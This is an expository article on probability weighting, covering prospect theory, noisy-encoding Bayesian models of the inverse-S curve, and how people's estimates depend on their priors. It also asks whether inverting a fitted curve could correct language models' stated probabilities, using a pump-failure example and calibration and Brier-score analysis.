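# Probability weighting in language models' stated probabilities, and whether a noise model can correct it

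## Weighted probabilities, stated probabilities and the meanings of decoding

Probability weighting is people's tendency, when choosing between gambles, to act as though small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Psychologists and economists have measured it since the 1970s. One explanation is that the brain stores probabilities noisily and then makes a sensible guess at the original values. Language models also state probabilities, as percentages or as phrases like "very unlikely". These stated probabilities may have the same distortion. If they do, an analyst with a good model of the noise might be able to remove it.

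An engineer describes a pump to a language model and asks for the chance that it will fail this year. Two in 100 pumps of this type fail within a year, but the model answers 10%. Several faults could produce that answer. The model's training text may have held no good data on such pumps, so that 10% is a fair reading of poor evidence. The model picks each digit partly at random, and may have happened to pick a high number this time. It may favour round numbers. Or it may raise every small probability in a regular way. In that case the 10% still carries the information that the chance is 2%, and anyone who knew how much the model raises each probability could recover the 2% with a formula.

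### The weighting curve

Prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, replaces each probability p in a simple gamble with a decision weight w(p). The weighting function w usually has an inverse-S shape, so w(p) is greater than p when p is small, less than p when p is large, and equal to p at 0 and 1.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated the curve from choices. They asked 25 graduate students to choose between a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, and each of a list of sure amounts. The point where a student's preference switched gave the gamble's cash value. The median cash value of a 1% chance of $200 was $10, five times its average payoff of $2. For a 99% chance of $200, it was $188, which is $10 less than the average payoff of $198.

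The simplest formula for such a curve is a straight line, once both probabilities are on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of p, written logit(p), is log(p/(1−p)). It is zero at p = 0.5 and runs off to minus and plus infinity at 0 and 1, so it stretches out the extremes. The line is

logit w(p) = g · logit(p) + c

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, list it among the classical forms under the name "linear in log-odds". With g = 1 and c = 0 there is no distortion. A slope g between 0 and 1 flattens the curve, and c shifts it up or down. Here is the calculation for g = 0.6 and c = 0:

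| p | logit(p) | 0.6 × logit(p) | w(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −3.89 | −2.34 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 2.34 | 0.912 |

This slope raises 2% to almost 9% and lowers 98% to 91%. A slope of about 0.565 would raise the pump's 2% to 10%.

People's weighting curves are lopsided and tend to cross the diagonal near one third, which a slightly negative c reproduces. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) derives the form w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), with a between 0 and 1, from axioms about preference. This curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, about 0.37, whatever the value of a. The choice of formula hardly matters at 2%, where Tversky and Kahneman's own, with their median parameter for gains of 0.61, gives a similar weight of 0.081. But they called their formula a reasonably good approximation only between 0.05 and 0.95, a range that excludes the pump's 2%, and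 they warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them.

### Overweighting is not overestimating

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the screen displayed the probabilities. A student who valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, the expected value of a 5% chance, still knew that the chance was 1% but gave it more weight in the choice. Kahneman and Tversky therefore distinguished overweighting a known probability when choosing from overestimating an unknown one when judging. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, a review of how people treat rare, high-impact events, Barberis calls it a "common misconception" that probability weighting concerns beliefs, and classes it as a feature of preferences. The distinction matters in practice because overestimation is an error, while it is less clear that overweighting is.

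Barberis cites evidence that people also overestimate how often rare causes of death occur. Overestimation and overweighting can then combine. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, predicted choices about uncertain events in two stages, from people's probability judgments and from their choices between gambles with known chances. *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty* likewise converts events into judged probabilities, and then converts those into decision weights. Someone who judges the pump's 2% to be 10%, and then weights that 10% with a slope of 0.6, will act as though the chance were 21%. An observer who sees only the action cannot tell how much each stage contributed. In Barberis's example of home insurance, a buyer who pays extra for a low deductible may overweight the chance of a claim or may overestimate it. Barberis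 finds that overestimation could also explain every financial puzzle he attributes to weighting.

The model's 10% for the pump is an estimate. The prompt did not give the true chance, and no decision depended on the answer. Prospect theory's weighting function is part of a theory of choice, so it makes no prediction about this estimate. Work on AI sometimes blurs the distinction between estimating a probability and weighting one in a choice. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training language models that uses prospect theory's account of how people value gains and losses. It explains weighting functions by the human tendency to "overestimate the chance of rare events", but leaves weighting out of the method.

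There is a reasonable argument that the weighting curve for choices also applies to estimates. If the distortion arises in how a mind represents probability, before any payoff is considered, it should affect both. Tong and colleagues fit one noisy-encoding account both to choices between lotteries and to people's judgments of the percentage of dots in a given colour. But the direction of the effect in people depends on how they learn the probabilities. Barberis describes experiments in which participants learned the chances by drawing samples, then chose as if they underweighted rare outcomes, partly because their small samples had missed those outcomes. A language model learns from text that mixes printed odds with reported events, so neither human result applies to it without further argument.

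### Four ways to get a probability out of a language model

The obvious way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), the prompt describes a case, names an event, and requests a single number between 0 and 1, without mentioning actions or payoffs. The researchers run the prompt five times in separate conversations and average the answers. A stated probability can also be a phrase, which an analyst must convert to a number before calculating with it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gave models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each.

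Another method uses the model's token probabilities instead of what it writes about its confidence. A language model produces text in tokens, short strings such as a word or a digit, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, an analyst can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D where the answer belongs and rescale them to sum to 1, as in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). For a longer answer, the usual formula, which *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) sets out, multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, so length alone tends to lower the score. A variant called P(True) avoids this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and taking the probability of the token "True". For models that reason in writing before they answer, *What Single-Prompt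 Accuracy Misses* (2026) warns that a probability read at the first token does not measure the probability of the final answer line.

An analyst without access to token probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 70 of 100 answers are B, the frequency is 0.7. This works as a measure of the model's confidence in an answer, but it can be badly wrong as an estimate of an event's probability. For example, a model that always gives the likelier answer will write "no" every time it is asked "Will this pump fail within the year?", whether its internal estimate is 2% or 40%. The count then measures how firmly the model settles on an answer. The token probability of "yes" has the same weakness. Sometimes, though, researchers want the probability that the model picks an option. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes simulated shoppers choosing between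 brands of diapers. Its main measure is the token probability of each brand at the moment of choice. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model to state, in percentages, how likely it was to buy each one.

Finally, an analyst can infer a probability from the model's choices. Some problems in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* offer insurance with a premium of 100 and a payout of 100/p\*, where the experimenters set the threshold p\*. With p\* = 0.05, the payout is 2,000, and the policy is worth buying only if the chance of the event exceeds 5%. A model should therefore insure the pump if it acts on a probability of 10%, but not if it acts on 2%. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) posed each decision at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and inferred the model's belief from the point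 at which its decision changed.

Inferring a probability this way requires the model's choices to flip only once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning gave a consistent sequence of choices in every case. With reasoning off, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the difficulty of the problem. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6, also with reasoning off, did so in less than half of cases on the harder problems. A grid that starts at 0.1 also cannot distinguish a belief of 2% from one of 9%. The difficulty Barberis described applies here too, because a model that overweighted small chances would make the same choices as one that overestimated them.

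These methods can give different results, and researchers disagree about which is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about stated and token confidence. Its own experiments show that which one appears better can change with the measurement procedure, even when the answers stay the same.

### Three things called decoding

"Decoding" a probability can mean three unrelated operations, and the proposal to correct a model's numbers by decoding them is easy to misread.

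People who build language models use "decoding" to mean token sampling, the random choice of the next token from the model's output distribution. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) gives the example of a stated confidence of 95, which the model generates as a 9 and then a 5, with other digits possible at each position. The paper proposes averaging over the possible digits instead of sampling one at each position. If the model would output 5% for the pump in half of all runs and 15% in the other half, the average is 10%. Using the average removes the randomness of sampling but doesn't bring the answer closer to 2%.

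In the theory of perception, Bayesian decoding is something the agent itself does. In Tong and colleagues' version, a true probability p produces an internal signal m = F(p) + ε, where F is a fixed increasing function and ε is random noise. The agent has access to m but not to p. It combines m with its prior, meaning its expectations about which probabilities are common, and uses the mean of the resulting distribution as its estimate of p. Given that prior, no other estimate based on m has a smaller expected squared error. For a particular p, though, the estimate can still be too high or too low on average, and the theory attributes the weighting curve to this bias.

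Inversion is the work of an outsider. An analyst fits g and c on events whose chances are known, then runs the line backwards from a stated probability q:

logit p = (logit q − c) / g

With g = 0.6 and c = 0, the engineer's 10% decodes to 2.5%, close to the true probability. The result depends heavily on the slope, g. If the analyst had fitted g = 0.8, it would be 6.0%, and with g = 0.5 it would be 1.2%.

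When the prior favours middling probabilities, Bayesian decoding moves a noisy reading toward them, and inversion moves the reported estimate away from them again. An agent that decodes well has already made the best use of its noisy signal, so it is far from clear that reversing this shift would make its estimate more accurate.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking whether a corrected probability is better takes some care, because we can observe whether a pump fails but not its 2% chance of failing. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 10% of the events a model puts at 10% should happen. If the model gives 10% for each of 1,000 pumps and 20 fail, its stated probability is 8 percentage points too high. Expected calibration error, a common summary, sorts the stated probabilities into bins and averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. *What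 Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* uses ten bins of equal width. The lowest bin covers everything up to 10%, so the errors can cancel out when a stated 1% is too low and a stated 9% is too high. Calibration groups events by their stated probability, whereas the distortion curve groups them by their true chance, so an estimate can pass one test and fail the other.

Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. If 5% of all machines fail, a model that answers 5% for every machine is calibrated and tells the engineer nothing about the pump. The Brier score penalises that as well. For a stated probability q it is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. When the true chance is p, the average score is

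p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from chance and can't be reduced. The second is smallest when q equals p, so stating the true probability gives the best average score. For the pump, stating 2% gives an average score of 0.0196 and stating 10% gives 0.0260. The difference is only 0.0064, the same penalty a model would get for stating 58% when the true probability is 50%.

Sun and colleagues explain why with an identity. The Brier score equals twice the average loss over all threshold decisions, from those where acting is worthwhile at almost any chance to those where it is worthwhile only near certainty. Mistaking 2% for 10% changes only the decisions whose thresholds lie between those two numbers. That is a small part of the range, but it includes the insurance decision, whose threshold is 5%, and may well include an engineer's decision about whether to buy a spare pump.

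The engineer has three questions to answer. The first is whether stated probabilities follow an inverse S or err in some other way, such as a constant upward shift. If they do follow an inverse S, the second is what causes it, since rounding, or imitating how people write about risk, might distort the probabilities much as noise would. The third, whatever the cause, is whether correcting for the curve makes the probabilities more accurate for events not used to fit it.

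## How noisy encoding produces the weighting curve in people

Suppose an inspector reads that 2% of pumps of a certain type fail each year, and an hour later has to give the figure from memory. If her memory is noisy, her answer will vary from one occasion to the next. In models of noisy encoding, the same noise also makes her answer too high on average. Researchers disagree about which property of the encoding causes this upward shift, and the experimental evidence is mixed.

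### From a noisy signal to a biased estimate

Tong and colleagues give the noise ε in their signal, m = F(p) + ε, a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The increasing function F may be steeper in some places than in others. Where it is steep, nearby probabilities produce widely spaced signals, and noise seldom makes one look like another. The precision of the encoding at p is therefore the slope of F divided by the size of the noise:

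√J(p) = F′(p) / σ

J(p) is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much a noisy signal reveals about the quantity that produced it.

The log-odds scale is a convenient choice for F. On this scale, the pump's 2% becomes −3.89. Adding one unit of noise gives a reading of 5.3%, and subtracting one unit gives 0.7%. The two readings average 3.0%, because noise that is symmetric on the internal scale is asymmetric on the probability scale. An inspector who reported her readings without adjusting them would therefore already overestimate the risk on average.

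A Bayesian inspector also uses her prior. If she considers all probabilities equally likely, this raises her estimate further, because the values above her reading that could have produced the signal span a wider range of probabilities than those below it. Her estimate is therefore more biased at 2%, even though this method minimises her average squared error.

Tong and colleagues derive a general formula for the conditional bias, which is the average estimate for events of true probability p, minus p. It is a sum of three terms:

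| Term | Formula | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary regression | A₁ · sign(0.5 − p) / √J(p) | Pushes them inward from 0 and 1 |
| Likelihood repulsion | (1 − A₂) · d/dp [1/J(p)] | Pushes them away from precisely encoded probabilities |
| Prior attraction | (1 − A₃) · (1/J(p)) · d/dp [log prior(p)] | Pulls them toward expected probabilities |

The formula is an approximation for small noise, with an error of order σ⁴. The sign function is +1 below one half and −1 above it. The factors A₁, A₂ and A₃ are positive and shrink to zero when F(p) is many noise-widths away from both F(0) and F(1). Boundary regression therefore matters only near the ends of the scale, where it outweighs the other terms.

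Boundary regression occurs because no probability lies below 0 or above 1, so an estimate of a true 0% can err only upward. Likelihood repulsion is the lopsidedness in the inspector's case. Her precision falls as the probability moves from 2% toward the middle of the scale, and her estimates also drift toward the middle. Prior attraction pulls estimates toward what the person already expects, and the factor 1/J(p) makes this pull strongest where the signal is poorest.

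With an exact log-odds encoding, F(0) and F(1) are infinitely far away. The A factors then vanish and the bias becomes

2σ²p(1−p)(1−2p) + σ²p²(1−p)² · d/dp [log prior(p)]

With a flat prior, only the first part remains. It is zero at 0, 0.5 and 1, positive below 0.5 and negative above it, which produces an inverse-S curve. For σ² = 0.1, it raises 2% to 2.4% and lowers 98% to 97.6%. The error is largest at 21%, which becomes 23%. Raising 2% to 10% would take far more noise, at a level where the formula is no longer accurate.

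### Why precision has to peak at both ends

People who are unsure fall back on a typical probability, but this pull toward the prior explains only the smaller part of the effect.

Suppose F(p) = p, so precision is the same everywhere. Then 1/J is constant, its derivative is zero, and likelihood repulsion disappears. Boundary regression remains and is strongest at 0 and 1, so a person with this encoding would make large errors about impossible or certain events. Weighting curves have the opposite pattern, with no error at the two ends and errors that grow further in. A prior that favours intermediate probabilities pulls estimates more strongly toward the middle but doesn't remove the errors at the ends.

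Boundary regression would vanish completely at 0 and 1 only if precision there were infinite, which Tong and colleagues call biologically implausible. High but finite precision keeps it small. Likelihood repulsion must then produce most of the distortion further from the ends. It has the right sign on both sides only if 1/J increases between a probability of 0 and the middle of the range, then decreases toward 1, so precision must be high near both ends and low between them. Tong and colleagues call this a U-shaped allocation of encoding resources and treat it as their main prediction.

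The prior may contribute little near the ends of the probability scale. At p = 0.02, the log-odds formula gives a likelihood repulsion of 0.038σ² and a prior attraction of only 0.00038σ² times the slope of the log prior. For the two to be equal in size, the prior density would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 with every percentage point. But if the inspector expects extreme probabilities to be common, so that her prior is flat on the log-odds scale, prior attraction points toward the nearer end and cancels exactly half of the repulsion.

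This argument depends on what happens at 0 and 1, where there is little evidence. The dots and priced gambles that Tong and colleagues analyse have probabilities from 1% to 99%, and their fitted precision is finite at both ends, which allows a small error there. Experiments can measure errors close to 0 and 1, so those errors support U-shaped precision better than the formal requirement that w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1.

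Weber's law also gives a reason to expect such an encoding, since people tell numbers apart by their ratio more than by their difference. If someone encodes the numbers of black and white dots on logarithmic scales, the natural single signal for the proportion is the difference between the two logarithms, which is the log-odds. Adding a small constant to each count keeps precision finite near 0 and 1. On the log-odds scale, 5% and 10% are 0.75 apart, while 40% and 45% are only 0.20 apart. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, cite experiments in which people did compare fractions more accurately near 0 and 1 than near one half. Robson, Steiner and Kocourek (2024) reach a related conclusion with a model in which the optimal encoding samples low-probability events more often than their probability warrants.

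### The rival accounts

Most noise accounts of probability weighting consist of an encoding and a prior. The simplest encoding is uniform. Tong and colleagues attribute it to Fennell and Baddeley's 2012 model, which combines uncertainty with a prior and in which the distortion comes mostly from the ends of the scale.

They place Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff's (2025) *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions in Noisy Inference* in the same group. But Bedi and colleagues attribute the push away from boundaries to encoding as well as to inference, so a model with uniform encoding is an imperfect test of their account.

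Their three preregistered experiments, with 71, 69 and 59 participants, tested the effect of boundaries by adding new ones. In the first, participants valued lotteries after instructions that introduced a boundary at 50%. Their responses fell for probabilities just below 50% and rose for those just above it, which split the usual curve into two smaller ones. Boundaries at 34% and 66% produced three curves, both for lotteries and for perceptual estimates. Showing probabilities as more complicated fractions strengthened the distortion near 0 and 1, as a noise account predicts, and answers varied less close to a boundary. The results show that the range people expect shapes the curve, but they don't establish boundary repulsion as the cause, since a flexible prior that stops at 50% would also push estimates away from 50%.

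Other accounts start from log-odds, such as the bounded log-odds model of Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020). In this model, a person converts p to log-odds, clips the value at an upper and a lower limit, and averages the result with a fixed anchor. The anchor gets more weight when p(1−p) is large, so probabilities near 0.5 move furthest toward it. Noise is added to this average, which the person then converts back to a probability without the optimal inference of the Bayesian model. Tong and colleagues prove that when the limits are removed and the noise is small, this model has the same bias as a Bayesian model with log-odds encoding and a single-peaked prior.

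Khaw and colleagues also use log-odds with normal noise, but their decision-maker infers optimally from a prior that is flat over a range of log-odds. They add noise to the encoding of payoffs and the choice of a response.

Enke and Graeber's 2023 account centres on cognitive uncertainty, people's sense that they don't know exactly what a lottery is worth. *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) compares its own model with a version of this account in which a person receives n yes-or-no signals, each "yes" with probability p, and infers p from the count. The precision is then √(n/(p(1−p))), which is also U-shaped, though less sharply than with log-odds. According to Khaw and colleagues' summary of the experiments, people who expressed more uncertainty about a valuation gave valuations further from the lottery's average payoff. Presenting the probabilities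 less clearly had the same effect.

In all these models the encoding is fixed in advance. Frydman and Jin instead derive it from the prior. Their person also has n yes-or-no signals, but the probability of a "yes" is

θ(p) = sin²(πG(p)/2)

where G(p) is the share of the prior that lies below p. This rule maximises the information that the signals carry about p. It makes precision proportional to the prior density, so that people encode the probabilities they meet often most accurately. Neuroscientists call this principle efficient coding.

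Tying precision to the prior reverses the effect of a common probability. If √J(p) = k · f(p), where f is the prior density, then away from the boundaries

likelihood repulsion = −2f′(p) / (k²f(p)³)

prior attraction = +f′(p) / (k²f(p)³)

If the encoding adapts to the prior, repulsion from a peak in the prior is twice as strong as attraction to it, so estimates move away from the peak. If the encoding is fixed, a new peak adds only attraction, so estimates move toward it. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two accounts by changing which probabilities people see most often.

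### Dots, prices and gambles

Tong and colleagues fitted versions of the Bayesian model to each participant's data separately. In the most flexible version, the encoding and the prior could each take any smooth shape, which they represented by values at 200 points. Other versions forced the encoding to be uniform, to follow bounded log-odds, or to match the prior.

In the first dataset, 86 people looked briefly at 200 to 600 black and white dots and clicked on a scale to estimate the percentage of one colour. Most saw eleven different percentages, from 1% to 99%, in 330 or 660 trials. Uniform encoding fitted poorly near the ends because it could produce the inward shift only through boundary regression. The flexible version fitted best and recovered a precision curve with sharp peaks near 0 and 1. Likelihood repulsion accounted for most of the flexible version's bias. Bounded log-odds encoding,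 with only two adjustable parameters, fitted comparably well. The results are therefore strong evidence against uniform encoding but weaker evidence for any particular U shape.

Participants' estimates varied less near 50% than on either side of it. A prior with a sharp peak at 50% explains this, because a strong expectation reduces the effect of noise on the estimates. The model of Zhang, Ren and Maloney predicts the most variation in the middle, so it cannot reproduce this pattern.

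The researchers then analyzed lottery prices from 75 of the same people. Each participant made a series of choices between a gamble and sure amounts, which narrowed down the gamble's cash value. There were 165 gambles, with payoffs up to $800. The researchers assumed a power function for the value of money and used it to infer from each price the weight the participant gave the probability. The flexible version again fitted best, and its precision peaked at both ends of the probability range. The same shape in estimates and prices suggests a common mechanism, but the two results come from the same people, and the implied weights depend on the assumed value function.

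The largest dataset contained 187,150 choices between gambles by 153 people, from a 2015 competition in predicting human choices. The model gave gains and losses separate priors but a shared encoding. Its flexible version beat Prelec's formula and the straight line in log-odds, and the recovered precision was again U-shaped. But choices are less direct evidence about encoding than estimates are. Attention alone can produce a curved weighting function, as Zilker and Pachur showed in *Nonlinear Probability Weighting Can Reflect Attentional Biases in Sequential Sampling*. They simulated choosers who differed in how much attention they gave to safe and risky options, then fitted prospect theory to the simulated choices.

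None of these datasets shows whether noise affects the probability itself or the finished valuation. Khaw and colleagues point out that in Enke and Graeber's experiments the payoff was the same on every trial, so a lottery's expected value was proportional to its probability. A person who calculated the expected value perfectly but remembered it noisily would give the same answers as one who misread the probability.

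To separate the two, they asked 28 students to bid for lotteries with eleven probabilities and five sizes of payoff, as gains and as losses. Each student saw the same lottery eight times, so the researchers could measure how much the bids varied. For gains, students bid more than the expected value when the probability was 10% or less, and less than the expected value when it was 30% or more. Larger payoffs lowered the bid relative to the expected value, most of all when the probability was small. Noise in the separate encoding of probabilities and payoffs fitted these bids much better than noise in the expected value. Adding noise in choosing the response improved the fit further. The resulting model, with three free parameters for noise, scored 3,236 on the Bayes information criterion, against 3,257 for the best purely descriptive model, which had 69 parameters. The criterion combines a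 measure of fit with a penalty for parameters, and a lower score is better.

### When people's expectations change

Tong and colleagues gave 26 people the same dot task to test the effect of a new prior. The percentages clustered around two peaks, equally far above and below 50%, whose positions differed between participants. Each person judged at least 740 displays. If people learn such a distribution and their encoding stays the same, their estimates should move toward both peaks. Under a model with a single anchor, estimates can move toward only one point, and if the encoding matches the prior, they should move away from the peaks.

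The estimates moved toward both peaks. They were too high just below a peak and too low just above it. The prior the researchers recovered from the answers also had two peaks, close to the true ones, while the recovered precision stayed U-shaped. With only 26 participants, a few unusual people could produce such a result, so the researchers repeated the model comparison on 10,000 random resamples of the group. The flexible model beat the matched-encoding model in 98.1% of the resamples and the single-anchor model in all of them.

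In a different experiment on the same question, Frydman and Jin found nearly the opposite. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 532, after preregistered exclusions for inattention and for prices that fell as the probability rose. Participants priced lotteries that paid $25 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The screen showed p as a number and as a coloured bar. In the first 30 trials, p came mainly from one part of the scale, to change which probabilities people expected. Six test trials followed, and everyone assigned to the same test range saw the same probabilities.

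Dividing each price by $25 gives the probability that the participant seemed to act on, assuming each extra dollar is worth the same to them. The table shows how many points this implied probability rose for each one-point rise in the true probability. People "used to other probabilities" had practised on middle probabilities when the test range was low or high, and on extreme probabilities when the test range was in the middle. The replication is an earlier, similar experiment with 600 people.

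| Test range | Used to this range | Used to other probabilities | Replication: this range | Replication: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–31% | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 38–62% | 1.21 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| 69–89% | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

In every row, people responded more strongly to differences between probabilities they were used to. This effect was not statistically significant for the high range in the main experiment (p = 0.16), but it was in the replication. After trial 15, Frydman and Jin also asked participants which probabilities they expected next. Those who expected a given range more strongly were more sensitive to it on the test trials, at least 15 trials later.

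The effect is strikingly large, given that the probability was shown on the screen as a number. The experiment is less informative about the ordinary weighting curve. If each extra dollar is worth the same to participants, they did not overweight small probabilities at all. The fitted lines put a 20% chance at 14.5% for people used to low probabilities and 11.4% for those used to middling ones. Overweighting appears only if each extra dollar is worth less than the last.

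Before the first trial, the average participant expected middling probabilities more than extreme ones. Efficient coding would turn that prior into a curve that is steepest in the middle, where an inverse S is flattest. Frydman and Jin also report that the theory works only if people choose the encoding that maximises information. Under the assumption that people instead choose the encoding that earns the most money in the experiment, the curve barely changed with the prior.

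The two groups' results are hard to reconcile. Estimates that move toward a peak change less than the true probability does near it, so the slope there is shallow. Frydman and Jin instead found steep slopes at common probabilities. They calculated that a fixed log-odds encoding predicts the wrong direction for their data, as does the encoding they attribute to Enke and Graeber. Tong and colleagues found that matched encoding predicts the wrong direction for theirs. A single theory would have to explain why encoding adapts within 30 lottery prices but not within 740 judgments of dots. Perhaps prices and perceptual estimates involve different processes, or people who have just seen a narrow range of lotteries use the price scale differently. Neither experiment was designed to rule out these possibilities.

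They do agree that the curve depends on which probabilities a person has recently seen, so it is not a fixed property of that person. This makes inversion harder in practice, because a slope g fitted to one set of probabilities may be wrong for the same person facing another set.

### How much the fit proves

The flexible Bayesian model has up to 403 parameters per person in the dot task, so we would expect it to fit well. To account for this, Tong and colleagues penalised it for every parameter, even though its smoothness constraint makes the effective number smaller, and it still outperformed the other models. They also divided each person's trials into ten parts, fitted the models to nine and predicted the tenth, and it again did best. They argue that the shape of the precision curve matters more than the fit. The model could have recovered almost any curve, but it recovered a U-shaped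 one from the dot, pricing and choice data, and again when the prior had two peaks.

The second reply is more persuasive, and the structure of the model strengthens it. Many combinations of encoding and prior can produce the same average bias. But precision also controls how much a person's answers scatter, since the mean squared error of an estimate is about 1/J(p) when noise is small. A precision curve that explains the bias therefore has to fit the scatter too, which single answers would not reveal.

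*Noise in Cognition* (2024) argues that sensing and responding may contribute little of the variation in human judgments, and that most of it arises in the thinking between them. It also criticises treating noise as an independent, normally distributed addition to a signal, as most noisy-encoding models do. Other theories place the randomness elsewhere. In the Bayesian sampler, for example, it arises because a person judges a probability from a few imagined cases. *Noise and Bias* proposes that people mix noisy calculation with rules of thumb, and reports support from two experiments. If that is right, part of the bias comes from the rules, and a model that attributes it all to noise will misestimate the precision of the encoding.

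### Distortion without risk

If the weighting curve comes from noise in how people represent proportions, it should also appear in tasks without risk. The dot task is one such task. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested another that involves valuing money. He described a lottery as 100 boxes, of which, say, 10 contain $25 and the rest nothing. The participant receives the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, which here is $2.50 for certain. Participants overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, much as they did with lotteries. People who made larger errors on mirrors also valued lotteries further from their expected value.

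Frydman and Jin and Khaw and colleagues both cite the result as what their noise theories predict, because a person who encodes "10 out of 100" noisily will do so whether or not the draw is random. But the result's reliability is disputed.

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one comprehension error. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly their payout and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25 above 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among participants with no comprehension errors, 12.4% gave incoherent answers.

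Simonsohn attributes the pattern to careless answering. Someone who picks an amount at random will usually overvalue 10% of $25, because most of the scale lies above $2.50, and undervalue 90% of $25. Random answers can distort average stated probabilities in the same way. If one answer in ten is a random point between 0 and 100% and the rest are exact, the average answer is 6.8% for a true 2% and 93.2% for a true 98%. These averages look like weighted probabilities, although nobody has misperceived anything. Random answering moves the mean much more than the median, so the argument came to centre on which of the two to use.

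Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that his finding survives in the error-free group if it is tested with means rather than medians. In that group, mean valuations of mirrors still differed significantly from the correct amounts in every task, and errors on mirrors still correlated with departures on lotteries. He called the median a "knife's edge" statistic for these data. About three quarters of all deviations went in the direction prospect theory predicts. He also objected to the exclusions, because the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they received feedback.

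His point about training is fair, and dropping everyone who made one early mistake is a severe rule. But the direction of the errors doesn't settle the question, because random answers would lean the same way. A correlation between tasks could also arise if some people were careless throughout. George Wu, one of the critics, ran a better test that avoids the price scale. He asked people to choose between two options, so random answers would push the result toward an even split instead of toward an inverse S. According to Data Colada, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. The lottery result was mixed, as only half the participants chose the 10% gamble.

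In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that riskless tasks can produce the pattern, but argues that this supports probability weighting, since Kahneman and Tversky derived it from general principles of perception and never called it rational. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies having rejected prospect theory, which he regards as a description of behaviour.

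If the critics are right about mirrors, noise accounts lose some support but are not refuted, because a participant who understands a mirror can multiply 10% by $25 and skip the noisy impression. The same participants could have multiplied for the lotteries too, yet their prices still departed from the average payoff. Some of the curve in lottery prices may therefore reflect what people want from a gamble, and a model of noise in the probability would not remove that part.

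The dot experiments are less exposed to this problem because participants estimated a proportion and had nothing to gain or lose from it in the task. Careless answers are also less of a concern, because Tong and colleagues' model includes a separate rate of random guessing, and random clicks across the scale would not pull estimates toward two peaks. These experiments are also the closest human counterpart to asking a language model for a probability, since both ask for an estimate rather than a price.

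## When undoing a pull toward the prior helps and when it harms

In the noisy-encoding models, people make systematic errors even when they use their poor signals optimally. Subtracting the measured errors can make their estimates better or worse, and the average error at each probability is not enough to tell which.

### A biased estimate can be calibrated

Suppose an agent must estimate the chance that a type of pump fails within a year. Its only evidence is a random sample of 10 such pumps. If x of them failed, it reports

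r = (x + 1) / 12

This is the Bayesian estimate for an agent that initially considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The prior has the same effect as adding two pumps to the sample, one that failed and one that did not.

If the true chance is 2%, the sample contains no failures 82% of the time, and the agent reports 8.3%. Most other samples contain one failure, and the agent then reports 16.7%. The average report is 10%. For a true chance p, the average report is (10p + 1)/12, so the conditional bias is (1 − 2p)/12. This is +8 percentage points at 2%, zero at 50% and −8 points at 98%. Small chances come out too high and large ones too low, as in an inverse S, but the bias does not vanish at 0 and 1 as it would in a true inverse S.

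Yet the reports can be perfectly calibrated. If the true chances for 1,100 types of pump are spread evenly from 0 to 1, every value of x is equally likely, so about 100 types get each possible report. Among the 100 types with no failures in the sample, the true chances average 8.3%, which is what the agent reported. The same holds for every other report. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, derives the general rule that Bayesian estimates are calibrated if the true values follow the prior distribution.

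Inverting the average curve turns r into (12r − 1)/10, which is x/10, the share of failures in the sample. This removes the conditional bias, so the corrected reports for 2% pumps average 2%. But the mean squared error rises by one fifth, from 1/72 to 1/60. The 100 types with no failures in the sample now have a stated chance of failure of 0%, although about 8 in every 100 new pumps of these types will fail.

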